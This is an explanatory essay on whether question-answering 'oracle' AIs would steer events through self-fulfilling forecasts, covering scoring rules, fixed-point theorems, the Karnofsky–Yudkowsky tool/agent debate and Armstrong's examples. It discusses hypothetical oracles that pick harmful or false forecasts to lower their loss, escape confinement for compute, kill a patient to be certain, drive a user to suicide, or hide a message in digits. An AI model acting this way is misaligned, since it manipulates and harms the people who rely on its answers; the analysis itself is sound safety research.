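# Would a question-answering AI manipulate the world to make its predictions come true?

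## Oracles, and predictions that change what they predict

An oracle AI answers questions and takes no other action in the world, leaving people to decide what to do with its answers. *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and reasoning, credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and describes the design as a regularly proposed way to make a superintelligent system that is friendly to people.

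Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, explain the reasoning for building an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They see no strong reason to think that human-level intelligence is an upper limit for machines. A system well above that level would have great power to direct the future, and its goals might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved considerably harder than expected. Confining the system to answering questions seems to avoid the problem, because a machine that cannot act has few ways to pursue a bad goal. However, they think even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. They review methods of control, from physical confinement to limits on which questions people may ask, and consider whether the oracle might talk its keepers into doing something.

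*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) describes a current form of this idea, the work by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues on "non-agentic" predictors, or "Scientist AIs". Such a system would only make predictions and would have no goals of its own. The hope is that it could not develop the drive to reshape the world that makes goal-directed systems dangerous.

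Oracle AI also tests the more general claim that advanced AI is dangerous unless its makers specifically engineer it to be safe. The usual argument for that claim is that a very capable system pursuing almost any goal will eventually conflict with human interests. A question-answering machine looks like a counterexample, because it could forecast far better than any person while apparently having no goals. If that is right, the argument applies to AI agents but not to at least one useful kind of advanced AI. But the argument holds in one of its harder cases if an oracle would end up steering the world through its answers.

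Some questions people might ask an oracle are about settled facts, such as whether a number is prime, which don't depend on who asks or what they hear. Questions about the future are less settled, because the answer can reach people whose actions affect the outcome. An oracle that answers such questions is a predictor, a system that outputs a forecast, usually a probability.

### Grading a forecast

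Developers train a predictor by adjusting it to lower its loss, a number that measures how wrong each prediction was. For yes-or-no events, a standard loss is the quadratic score, or Brier score. It is the square of the difference between the announced probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of a 70% chance of rain, the loss is (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if it rains and 0.7² = 0.49 if it stays dry.

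Suppose the forecaster really does believe that the chance is 70%. By announcing 70% it can expect a loss of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises the expected loss to 0.25, and so does hedging at 50%. The general formula shows why. If the forecaster believes q and announces p, then

expected loss = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself and is largest when q is one half. The second term penalizes announcing something other than one's belief. It disappears only when p = q, so an honest prediction scores best.

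A grading rule with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that such rules could serve as the training objective for an oracle AI. Developers already use one of them, the logarithmic score, to train large language models to predict text. It grades a forecast by the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened, and its negative is the cross-entropy loss used in that training.

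All of this assumes that q does not depend on what the forecaster announces. That is a safe assumption for tomorrow's rain. As the sociologist Robert Merton remarked, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. But the assumption fails for many questions people would want to ask an oracle, and then the term q(1 − q), which the announcement previously could not affect, depends on it too.

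### When the announcement changes the odds

The reaction function f(p) is the probability of the event once the prediction p is public and people have responded to it. The baseline is the probability of the event if nobody reads any prediction. For the comet, f(p) equals the baseline for every p.

Predicting that a bank will fail can make it fail. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates this with a parable about the Last National Bank, a flourishing and solvent institution in 1932. A rumour spreads that the bank is insolvent, enough depositors believe it and withdraw their money, and the withdrawals ruin the bank. The probability of collapse was low before the rumour, and the rumour alone raised it.

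Oesterheld and colleagues put numbers on a similar case. A newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their savings. The reaction function in their example is

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

If the newspaper prints 30%, readers are only mildly alarmed and the chance of a run is about 25%, so the forecast was too high. If it prints 70%, the chance is about 72%, so the forecast was too low. Only forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% turn out exactly right, because at each of these values one of the brackets is zero and f(p) = p. A prediction that is still correct after it is announced is called self-consistent, and its value is a fixed point of f.

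The 90% forecast is also self-fulfilling in the ordinary sense. It is correct because the newspaper printed it, and had the newspaper printed 10% there would probably have been no run. (Oesterheld and colleagues apply the word "self-fulfilling" to every fixed point. The narrower use is closer to Merton's, and it keeps apart a forecast that merely survives its own publication and one that owes its truth to it.)

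The opposite happens when people heed a warning. Suppose a river has an 80% chance of flooding a town if nobody reads a forecast, and residents pile up sandbags in proportion to the probability announced, so that a forecast of p makes the actual chance f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. Announcing 80% then lowers the chance of a flood to 32%, which makes the forecast badly wrong even though 80% was the correct figure without it. This is a self-defeating prediction, which Merton called the "suicidal prophecy" in a footnote. Correcting the forecast to 32% does not help, because the residents then relax and the chance climbs back to about 61%. Only a forecast of 50% is accurate, because it leads the residents to do just enough to make the chance 50%.

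### The debate over public forecasts, 1928 to 1957

Social scientists asked whether such a number always exists long before anyone asked it about machines. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because a public forecast can negate itself, as Perdomo (2025) recounts in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*. In one of Morgenstern's illustrations, Sherlock Holmes flees from Professor Moriarty by train. If Moriarty expects Holmes to ride through to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off early. But Moriarty can work that out as well, and so on without end. Every prediction of where Holmes will go gives somebody a reason to make it false. Morgenstern also thought an economy was too complex for the regular patterns that forecasters at Harvard were looking for, according to the blog post *Morgenstern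 Dismissed Harvard's ABC Curves Saying Economic Forecasting Is Inherently Impossible* (2019). A sufficiently capable predictor might overcome that complexity, but the circularity would remain.

Twenty years later, Merton introduced the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and defined it as a false description of a situation that leads to new behaviour, which then makes the description true. He added that the prophet will cite what happened as proof of having been right all along. This matters for any predictor that people judge by its record, because a correct prediction that a bank will fail looks the same on that record whether the bank was already going to fail or the prediction caused the failure. In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, Biggs (2009) makes this misunderstanding part of the definition, requiring that at least some of the people involved fail to see that their own belief helped to produce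 what they took for independent fact.

Karl Popper gave the phenomenon another name in *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957. He called it the "Oedipus effect", after the king who fulfilled an oracle's prophecy by trying to escape it, and used the term for any influence of a prediction on the predicted event. His doubt was milder than Morgenstern's. According to Lowe's *The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (2018), Popper considers whether the effect might endanger objective or precise prediction in social matters. In a passage from the preface quoted in the essay *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he allows that his case against predicting the course of history does not rule out every kind of social prediction.

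By then, *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) and a paper by Herbert Simon on election forecasts from the same year had answered the mathematical part of the question. Both proved that a correct public prediction exists under fairly mild conditions. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) explains the first paper clearly. Grunberg and Modigliani considered a commodity market where the price depends on what suppliers expect it to be, and their expectations depend on the published forecast. They distinguished a private prediction, which the forecaster keeps to himself, from a public one. If the forecaster can work out the private prediction, and if the price responds continuously to the published forecast and stays within bounds, then there is some forecast that will be correct when published. They concluded that the main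 difficulties of social prediction are those of private prediction, and that making a prediction public does not in itself make it impossible to predict correctly.

For a single probability, the proof needs only a drawing of a square. The announced probability runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom, and the resulting probability runs from 0 to 1 up the side. The two are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction function f is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. At the left edge the announcement is 0, and the resulting probability cannot be lower than 0, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the announcement is 1, and the resulting probability cannot be higher than 1, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. A curve without jumps cannot get from above the diagonal to below it without meeting it, and where they meet, f(p)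 = p. Forecasts over more than two outcomes need Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology that generalises this argument.

### What the theorem leaves open

If f has jumps, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose a city raises its flood barrier whenever the forecast is 50% or higher, and a flood has a 10% chance with the barrier up and a 90% chance with it down. Any forecast of 50% or more produces a 10% chance, and any lower forecast produces a 90% chance, so no forecast is right, because the curve jumps over the diagonal at 50%. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modelled a whole economy of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even when the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

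Perdomo shows that a forecaster who may randomise can handle the jumps, but only under a weaker notion of correctness. In the city with the barrier, the forecaster could announce 49% about half the time and 50% otherwise. The forecasts then average roughly 50%, and floods happen about half the time, so the forecasts pass any test too coarse to distinguish 49% from 50%. A resident who reads "49%" on a particular day is still badly misled. But the result holds for reaction functions of any shape. Palacio-Vera observes that the forecaster in the 1954 model has to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast, and might never find the right number even though it exists. Perdomo's forecaster instead starts without that knowledge and learns from the outcomes that follow its own predictions.

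For oracle AI, the more important gap is that the theorem guarantees at least one self-consistent answer but doesn't establish how many there are. In the flood example with the sandbags there is exactly one, because a falling curve can cross a rising diagonal only once. There is also exactly one whenever a change in the forecast always changes the probability by a smaller amount. There can be several when alarm causes more alarm and the curve is steeper than the diagonal over some stretch, as with the bank. Palacio-Vera similarly distinguishes people who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, such as drivers avoiding a traffic jam, from people who do the same, such as depositors in a run. When everyone does what they expect others to do and believes the forecaster, a correct public prediction can exist even where a correct private one does not, because publishing the prediction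 supplies the missing fact that determines the outcome.

Heitzig describes the trouble with self-consistency as "not existence but multiplicity". In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her company is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. Announcing 10% would make 10% correct, and announcing 90% would make 90% correct. Announcing 80% would also work, though precariously. Her question doesn't determine which of these numbers the oracle should give, but the number it gives affects the company's chance of success.

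The Brier score is a poor guide to which self-consistent answer people would want. At a self-consistent answer, p = q, so the penalty for misreporting is zero and the expected loss is q(1 − q). For the three answers about the bank, the expected loss is 0.09 at 10%, 0.24 at 60% and 0.09 at 90%. All three answers are honest. The Brier rule ranks the 60% answer worst and gives the other two the same score, even though the bank very probably survives under one and very probably fails under the other.

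A predictor would not necessarily compare the three losses and choose the answer with the lowest. One that did would be using its answer to make the world easier to predict. Another might print 90% because the evidence pointed that way, without considering the effect of printing it, and the depositors would still queue. Heitzig does not count this influence as a fault, since people consult an oracle in order to be moved by what it tells them, and locates the danger in the oracle's discretion over which answer to give. Does the danger of an oracle come from its predictions having effects, or from its choosing answers for the sake of those effects?

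## The two objections, premise by premise

Critics of oracle AI make two different arguments, which people often treat as one. The influence argument is that an oracle would steer events through its answers, because some answers score better than others once people have reacted to them. The accuracy-as-goal argument is that an oracle would pursue accuracy in general, and so would have reason to gain resources and control, much as an AI agent would. The arguments rest on different premises, so a design that addresses one may not address the other.

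### The influence argument

The argument needs four premises:

1. People act on the oracle's answers.
2. Its developers grade its answers against what then happens.
3. The system gives whichever answer it expects to score best, counting the effect of the answer itself.
4. The best-scoring answers lead to outcomes that people would not choose.

Premise 1 needs little defense, since people build oracles to use their answers. But how much an answer can affect the world depends on its form. A route planner that can only recommend one of two restaurants can change almost nothing through its user, while a system that draws circuit diagrams for engineers to build can change far more.

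Premise 2 depends on what the developers measure. Suppose a user asks for the quickest way to a hamburger restaurant. If the developers grade the answer on the distance to restaurants that existed when the user asked, no answer can change those distances. But if they use whatever restaurant exists when the user arrives, an answer that led somebody to open one next door would score very well.

Premise 3 concerns how the system picks its answer, which the grading rule alone does not determine. Developers could use the Brier score to grade two kinds of system. One estimates the probability q from the evidence and announces it. The other treats q as something that changes with the forecast p it announces, calculates the expected loss for each possible p, and announces the p with the lowest expected loss. Both would give the same answer on a question like the return of Halley's comet, where the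 forecast can't affect the outcome, so a good record on such questions is no evidence about which kind of system the developers have.

Premise 4 is a claim about how people react, and it isn't always true. In the sandbag example, the best-scoring forecast is 50%, and announcing it lowers the chance of a flood from 80%. The argument depends on cases where the answers that score well are harmful.

*Underspecification of Oracle AI* briefly argues that grading oracles on accuracy gives them an incentive to use their answers to make the world more predictable. Its example is a highly trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, which moves prices in the predicted direction. This supports premise 1 well. But "incentive" here only describes which answers would earn good grades. It affects what the oracle does only if the oracle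 selects its answers by their effects, or if training has favoured answers that had those effects, and this brief argument includes no case for either.

### The accuracy-as-goal argument

This one has three premises:

1. The system pursues accuracy over many predictions, and not only a good score on the present one.
2. More computing power, more control over its circumstances, easier questions and a simpler world would all make its predictions more accurate.
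3. It has some means of getting these things.

Premise 2 is the easiest to accept. Knowledge (XXG), a copy of an online encyclopedia, states it briefly: an oracle would have an incentive to escape its controlled environment to acquire more computational resources and perhaps control which questions people ask it. Both would help a system that aimed for a good average score. Calling this an "incentive" again assumes that the system has such an aim.

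LessWrong's entry on oracles records an argument that a question-answering AI must manipulate the world to make its predictions come true. An oracle could believe many things, very few of them correct. If it ends up with the correct ones, some method selected them, and that method is by definition an optimization process with the goal of selecting correct beliefs. The argument needs a further premise to conclude that such a process would change the world to match its beliefs. A program that fits a straight line to a table of measurements is an optimizer in the same sense, because it selects the line with the smallest error out of infinitely many. It does so by adjusting the line, and nothing in the procedure would lead it to adjust the measurements.

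Readers in a 2012 discussion thought that an oracle whose goal concerned only the current question would have no motive to influence later ones. One objected that many copies of a predictor, each answering a different question, might coordinate without communicating, with each copy nudging events to make the others' predictions come true. To do this, the predictors would have to reason about one another as strategic agents do, which goes well beyond forecasting.

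A simpler difficulty is that a single question can be enough to motivate manipulation. In one example from an online discussion, people ask an AI about a patient's medical condition. The AI can reach 90% reliability by reasoning from the data, but it can be certain of the answer if it escapes its confinement and kills the patient. The example needs a strong form of premise 3, because the AI has to do something other than answer. It also needs an AI that compares killing the patient and reasoning about the patient as two options. Another participant replied that a system which only draws inferences from its data makes no such comparison, and that a planning component would not arise on its own in an AI built without one.

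### A tool or an agent in a box

The early texts disagree about oracles partly because they describe different machines. *Thinking inside the box* describes a superintelligence whose own goals may be flawed. Such an oracle would be dangerous whether or not accuracy was its goal, since it could use its answers to further any other aim. Describing the oracle this way assumes the most contentious premise of both arguments, that the machine chooses its answers for their effects.

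Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this was the wrong machine to worry about. In a recorded conversation with Jaan Tallinn, a supporter of the Singularity Institute, he had suggested that a computer able to calculate how the world would respond to different actions could report the results instead of acting on them (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). The institute was a nonprofit that worked on making advanced AI "Friendly", meaning reasonably in harmony with what humans want. In May 2012, in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky criticised the institute for neglecting the difference between a tool and an agent. He complained that the Oracle AI literature, including *Thinking inside the box*, treated an oracle as an "agent trapped in a box".

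Karnofsky's model of a tool is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can follow it, change the settings or ignore it, and the program has no reason to trick anyone. He describes an agent and a tool as two sets of instructions that both begin by calculating which action A would maximize some parameter P, given a data set D. The agent then carries out A, while the tool summarizes the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and what else would have scored well. He accepts that a tool may misread a question and rank the wrong option first, but he sees no reason to expect deception, because neither of the tool's two steps instructs it to maximize anything in the world.

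This also answers much of the accuracy-as-goal argument. Karnofsky's tool takes D as fixed. If more data would help, the tool reports that and explains how to collect it, and people decide whether to do so. He doesn't claim that every route to advanced AI allows this separation. An enhanced copy of a human mind, for example, might not. But he thinks most routes that rule it out would also defeat the institute's plan to design the system's goals by hand.

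Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, had already raised doubts about oracles in *Dreams of Friendliness*, which asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of answering and whether it cares about them in the way its user does. If it does neither, it will not warn the user that acting on an answer would be disastrous. Neither of the two arguments covers this danger of a consequence-blind oracle.

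Yudkowsky's June 2012 reply to Karnofsky is mostly about how a tool would work. Karnofsky had sketched a program that would turn the user's request into a utility function (a rule that assigns a score to each outcome), go through all possible actions, predict what each would lead to, and report the one with the highest-scoring outcome. Yudkowsky pointed out that this sketch leaves out how the program understands what the user wants, models the world, finds a good plan without checking every possible one, and explains the plan to the user.

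Finding the plan is itself a serious problem. A program can exactly count the moves in any solution to a Rubik's Cube, yet researchers took about 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and about 15 more to produce a program that could solve any position in 20. A planner for real problems would have to search cleverly, and the plan it found would depend on its search method as well as its goal.

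The explanation matters most for the influence argument. Karnofsky's second step, summarizing the calculation in a user-friendly way, is a matter of display when the answer is a road map. It is harder when the tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer and no human can check that the protein will fold as promised. Users will soon tire of taking such answers on faith and ask for plans they can understand. The developers then need a measure of understanding, and a natural one is how well the user's beliefs about the plan match reality. If the program models the user, predicts that match for each explanation it could give, and selects the explanation with the best match, its answers have become actions that it chooses for their effects. It could improve the match by changing the user's beliefs or by changing reality.

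This gives premise 3 of the influence argument a definite mechanism, which *Thinking inside the box* and Karnofsky's sketch do not provide. It applies to a planner that searches over answers, the design Yudkowsky was criticising. The reply does not show that a system trained only to output probabilities would contain such a search, or that a tool could not avoid one. A program could print its calculation in a fixed format, which might be hard to follow. That would make it less useful, but it would not choose its words by their effect on the reader. Karnofsky's separation of steps still seems possible in that limited form.

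According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's summary of part of the tenth chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom says that an oracle could be either a tool that isn't agent-like or a rational agent that can act only through its answers. Premise 3 of the influence argument follows almost from the definition of the rational agent, but it would need a separate argument for the tool. A pocket calculator is already a superhuman oracle in a narrow domain, and neither argument applies to it. Bostrom also thinks that anyone able to make a good general oracle could probably make a generally capable AI. That worry is about what the oracle's makers could do next, and it would remain even if the oracle itself never influenced anything on purpose.

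### The patient who hears that death is certain

Yudkowsky illustrated the danger with an example from a commenter called Viliam_Bur. A user asks how to get rid of a disease as cheaply as possible. The oracle replies that there is no cure, that the user will unavoidably die soon, and that this report is 99.999% reliable. As the oracle predicted, the user despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

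Yudkowsky presents the case as what goes wrong when an oracle is graded on how accurate the user's resulting beliefs are, and the forecast of death does come true. But the answer also meets the request as the user phrased it, since the disease disappears at no cost. The case therefore works whether the oracle is maximizing the accuracy of the user's beliefs or fulfilling the request. Either way, the oracle has to predict how the user will react to each possible answer and choose on that basis, so premise 3 is part of the set-up. Yudkowsky adds that a different objective would only produce a different failure. An oracle that aimed at good outcomes by its own definition might tell users something false if believing it led to those outcomes, and one that aimed at the user's happiness might persuade the user to take drugs.

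The case looks different for a predictor that only gives a probability. Suppose the question is whether the patient will die within a year. If the predictor announces 40%, the patient continues treatment and has a 40% chance of dying. If it announces 99.999%, the patient gives up and is practically certain to die. The expected Brier loss is 0.24 for the first forecast and almost zero for the second. A predictor that compared these losses would announce 99.999%, but one that estimated the chance of death from the medical record, without comparing possible announcements, would have no reason to move away from 40%. The example therefore strongly supports premise 4, because the score favours the harmful answer, but it does not support premise 3.

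### The perverse donor

In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, invented a case where the damage has no natural limit. A donor can give a charity up to £2,000,000 and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. Before handing it over, the donor asks the charity to predict the size of the donation. Whatever prediction P the charity makes, the donor tears up the cheque and writes a new one for P − 1 pounds. Since the donation cannot go below zero, the only accurate prediction is £0, and the charity gets nothing. If the donor adds a pound instead, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

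Neither result depends on the size of the original cheque or the size of the step, which could be a hundred pounds or a penny. If the donor is also a regulator who can impose fines, so that the amount can fall below zero, the accurate prediction becomes the largest possible fine. A charity that predicts £1,000,000 receives £999,999. Eliminating that £1 error makes the prediction only slightly more accurate and costs the charity the full £999,999. Asking for less precision doesn't help much, because if any prediction within £1 counts as correct, every amount from nothing to £2,000,000 qualifies.

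Knowledge (XXG) credits Bostrom with suggesting that several slightly different oracles be built and their answers compared, as a check on dishonesty. This check would not catch this problem, because all the accurate oracles would answer £0.

The example does rely on a donor who follows the forecast pound for pound. Suppose instead that the donor moves only a fraction s of the way from £1,000,000 towards the forecast, and then takes off a pound. The accurate forecast is the one that solves

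P = 1,000,000 + s(P − 1,000,000) − 1,

which gives P = 1,000,000 − 1/(1 − s). If s is one half, the accurate forecast is £999,998. Even if s is 0.99 it is £999,900, and the charity hardly notices. To bring it down to zero, s has to be 0.999999. Armstrong grants that real donors are not like this, and that where predictions do decide outcomes, notably in politics, things tend to be on a knife edge anyway. The donor shows that accuracy alone sets no limit on how far a self-consistent prediction can be from the baseline. It isn't evidence that the distance is usually large.

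He worries more about predictions that suggest a new course of action. The owner of a company worth a million dollars, with yearly profits of a hundred thousand, asks an AI to forecast next year's profit. If the AI answers zero, the owner may conclude that a disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast correct. If the AI answers ten million, the owner may look for the one project that could earn that much and put everything into it. In another version, the AI predicts a profit of £192,116,518,914.20. The digits can be split into 19, 21, 16, 5, 18, 9, 14 and 20, which are the positions in the alphabet of the letters in SUPERINT, a hint to build a superintelligence that would then deliver exactly that profit. The story is far-fetched, but it weakens the assumption that an oracle restricted to a single number can't do much, because fourteen digits can carry a message.

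Armstrong says that whether a pure predictor would ever give such an answer depends on how well the strange predictions confirm themselves compared with ordinary ones, and on whether the AI could find them. A simple sequence predictor with no good model of the world probably could not find them. A commenter added that a predictor trained on the past would have no examples of these strange reactions to learn from. Armstrong replied that people already adjust their behaviour slightly to ordinary forecasts, and that a predictor could learn from those small reactions and build up gradually to larger ones, but he offered no experiment to show this.

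His cases don't fit the influence argument exactly, because he does not require the AI to aim at influence. The donor example works with even weaker assumptions than his. Suppose a forecaster meets such a donor repeatedly and each time announces the amount of the last donation. The forecaster will start at £1,000,000, then say £999,999, and reach zero after a million rounds. If each step were £100,000, it would take ten rounds. The charity ends up with nothing even though the forecaster never considers the effect of an announcement, so premise 3 is not necessary for harm. Without premise 3, however, there is no reason to expect the forecaster to search for the harmful answer.

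### An early dispute about premise 3

Commenters on Karnofsky's post addressed premise 3 directly. One said the real danger of an oracle comes from two properties together. By definition, an oracle has an implicit drive to give the predictions most likely to be correct, and a powerful enough oracle can also work out the effect of giving each one. The commenter argued that this combination would produce powerful self-fulfilling prophecies with no regard for human values.

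Another commenter replied that this would take a very specific architecture, one that evaluates its own outputs by what they do to its score. A tool would more likely maximize correctness without accounting for the act of giving the answer, and engineers would have to add the other behaviour on purpose. The commenter also argued from simplicity. A system that estimates how accurate each possible prediction would be once announced must already contain a powerful predictor, and an engineer could just use that predictor without building a maximizer around it. The commenter admitted that this was speculative.

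The response was that an AI's own behaviour follows from ordinary facts, such as how people designed and installed the system, and that the system has plenty of data about it. A general-purpose predictor could therefore take its own behaviour into account by default, just as it does the weather. The defender of the specific-architecture view partly conceded, agreeing that the answer depended on the algorithm. The defender added that a system with evidence that it had made self-fulfilling predictions in the past might keep making them.

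The response seems right about self-knowledge. A system that forecasts bank runs wouldn't need special programming to notice that newspapers print its forecasts, if its data included those newspapers. But knowing that a forecast will have an effect is different from choosing the forecast for that effect. A predictor can estimate what its own answer will be, and use that estimate to predict the outcome, without considering which answer would score best. Premise 3 follows only if the system also compares possible answers by their scores, and the response gives no reason why a predictor would do this by default.

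The self-modelling predictor must still know its answer in order to work out its answer. A participant in another online discussion suggested that the oracle first assume it will print a blank page, and predict what would follow. It would then assume that it will print that prediction, predict again, and continue until the report stops changing. For some questions, the report would never stop changing. Asked whether humanity will survive the year 2100, the oracle might find that "yes" makes people abandon their precautions and die, while "no" makes them take precautions and live, so neither answer would come true. If there is a report that would come true but this procedure fails to reach it, the oracle could instead go through all its possible reports until it found one.

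The participant thought that revising a forecast because publishing it would make it false already amounted to a kind of preference, since the oracle would favour futures in which a consistent report exists. An opponent answered that such revision ranks futures only by how likely they are. The opponent is right that such an oracle is not trying to make the world predictable. In the bank example, it would accept 60% as readily as 10% or 90%, although the Brier loss at 60% is much higher. But the figure it printed would depend on where its search happened to start or stop, and the depositors would act on that figure.

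The commenter who asked for a specific architecture was therefore right that premise 3 needs more than a powerful predictor. The argument from simplicity is weaker. It is a reasonable guess about what engineers would write by hand, but a system that learns from data gets its procedure for selecting answers from training, and that procedure may not be the one its developers would have thought simplest.

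## Three answers a predictor could give when its answer changes the outcome

Premise 3 of the influence argument describes one way for a predictor to choose its answer, and there are others. Even a predictor that knows the whole reaction function f still needs a rule for picking its forecast p. Three rules matter here:

- Report the score-maximizing prediction, which is the p with the lowest expected loss when the event has probability f(p).
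- Report a self-consistent prediction, which is any p with f(p) = p.
- Report the baseline, which is the probability the event would have if nobody read a forecast.

Only a score-maximizing predictor uses its influence to lower its own loss. A self-consistent predictor also has to model how people will react, but only to check whether an answer would be true, not to look for one that would score better. A predictor that reports the baseline doesn't need to model f.

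Oesterheld and colleagues count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster believes after releasing it, so every self-consistent prediction counts as honest. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a predictor honest if its data, prior assumptions and type of model determine its answers, with no influence from preferences about the answers' effects. A baseline forecast can also meet this second standard, as long as readers know which question it answers, but a score-maximizing forecast meets neither standard.

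### One town, three answers

A local newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of whether the town's petrol stations will run dry at the weekend. Drivers who read a high number fill up early, which makes a shortage more likely. Suppose that

f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p,

so every ten points on the forecast add five points to the chance of a shortage. If the paper prints nothing, drivers go by rumour and the chance is 30%.

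The self-consistent answer solves p = 0.2 + 0.5p, which gives 40%. The baseline answer is 30%. For the score-maximizing answer we need the expected Brier loss, which is (1 − p)² with probability f(p) and p² otherwise. Multiplied out, that is

p² − 2p·f(p) + f(p).

With this town's reaction function, the squared terms cancel and the loss is 0.2 + 0.1p. This is lowest at p = 0, so the score-maximizing predictor announces that a shortage is impossible.

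| Rule | Forecast printed | Chance of a shortage once printed | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score-maximizing | 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| Baseline | 30% | 35% | 0.23 |
| Self-consistent | 40% | 40% | 0.24 |

The 0% forecast is false, and the predictor has enough information to work that out. Being wrong by 20 points adds 0.04 to its loss, but a 20% chance is easier to forecast than a 40% chance, which lowers the other part of the loss, q(1 − q), from 0.24 to 0.16. In this town, the honest forecast has the worst score of the three and also produces the most shortages.

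The baseline forecast is wrong for a different reason. It would be correct if the paper had printed nothing, but the paper did print something, and the chance is now 35%. Heitzig makes this objection to baseline answers in general. Anyone who has read an oracle's reply is no longer in the situation the baseline describes, so for them it describes "the wrong world". This objection seems right if the reader wants to know what will happen, but it matters less if they want to know how things stood before anybody asked, as a regulator might when deciding whether a bank is sound.

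The predictor gives the extreme answer of 0% partly because the Brier score's penalty is never more than 1. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of 0% if the event happens, so a predictor graded on it has to avoid that answer. In the same town, its best-scoring forecast is about 18%, which makes the chance of a shortage about 29%, so the forecast is still about 11 points too low.

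Weaker influence also makes the distortion smaller. If f(p) = 0.3 + 0.25p, the self-consistent answer is 40% again, but the expected Brier loss is now 0.5p² − 0.35p + 0.3, which is lowest at 35%. The true chance is then 38.75%, so the predictor understates the risk by less than four points and reduces its expected loss only from 0.24 to 0.23875.

There is a general formula for straight-line reactions. If the slope is s and the self-consistent answer is c, the best forecast under the Brier score is

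c + s(c − ½)/(1 − 2s),

provided s is below one half and the result lies between 0 and 1. With a positive slope, the forecast moves away from 50%, and the move grows quickly as s approaches one half. From one half upwards, 0% or 100% is always among the best forecasts, however moderate the honest answer is.

When people act to prevent what they read about, the slope of f is negative and the distortion reverses. Suppose the chance of a flood is f(p) = 0.5 − 0.5p when the predictor forecasts p. The honest forecast is 33.3%. The score-maximizing forecast is 37.5%, which lowers the actual chance to 31.25%. The predictor exaggerates the risk because the warning leads residents to make a flood less likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

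### Two answers that would both come true

Each example so far has had one self-consistent answer. Now suppose investors will fully fund a new factory only if the published chance of its opening on time is at least 50%. With full funding the chance is 80%, and without it the chance is 30%. Both 80% and 30% are then self-consistent.

The expected Brier loss is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for a forecast of 80%, and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for a forecast of 30%. A score-maximizing predictor announces 80%, because an 80% chance leaves less uncertainty than a 30% one. An honest reporter has no reason to prefer either number, so its developers would have to give it another rule for such cases.

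In this case, the investors would probably like the choice that maximizes the predictor's score. But if the event were a strike with the same two probabilities, the predictor would still announce 80%, and the strike would probably happen.

The choice also depends on details of the grading that wouldn't matter for an ordinary forecast. Suppose the developers give the predictor one extra point whenever the event does not happen. This doesn't change what it should report about tomorrow's rain, because its forecast can't affect whether it rains, so the scoring rule is still proper. In the strike example, the expected scores become 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04 for announcing 80% and 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49 for announcing 30%, so the predictor switches to 30%. Two scoring rules that encourage honest weather forecasts equally well can therefore push the predictor in opposite directions when its forecast affects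 the outcome.

In the newspaper and bank example, a score-maximizing predictor would print none of the three self-consistent forecasts. Lowering the forecast from 10% to about 3% reduces the expected loss from 0.09 to about 0.078. But a forecast of 100% makes the chance of a run 94.6% and has an expected loss of only 0.054, so the predictor would announce that a run is certain. That forecast would be slightly too confident, and the bank would very probably fail because of it.

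### Why the honest answer rarely scores best

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, when forecasts have no effects, only an honest report gets the best expected score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no such rule guarantees that a self-consistent answer scores best when forecasts do have effects. For any strictly proper rule and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is a reaction function for which that probability is the only self-consistent answer but some other answer scores better.

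The proof starts with a case where forecasting any probability p makes p the true probability, so f(p) = p. Every forecast is then honest, but every strictly proper rule gives honest forecasts of some probabilities a higher expected score than others. Suppose 40% is our chosen answer, and the forecast's influence is weakened very slightly, so that any other forecast makes the true probability a little closer to 40% than the forecast was. Now only 40% is self-consistent. But a forecast that scored much better than 40% before is only a little wrong now, so it still scores better.

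For example, suppose a predictor is graded with the Brier score, and a forecast of p makes the event's probability f(p) = 0.04 + 0.9p. The slope is below one, so changing the forecast changes the probability by a smaller amount, and only a forecast of 40% is self-consistent. This honest forecast has an expected loss of 0.24. A forecast of 0% makes the event's probability 4% and has a much lower expected loss of 0.04.

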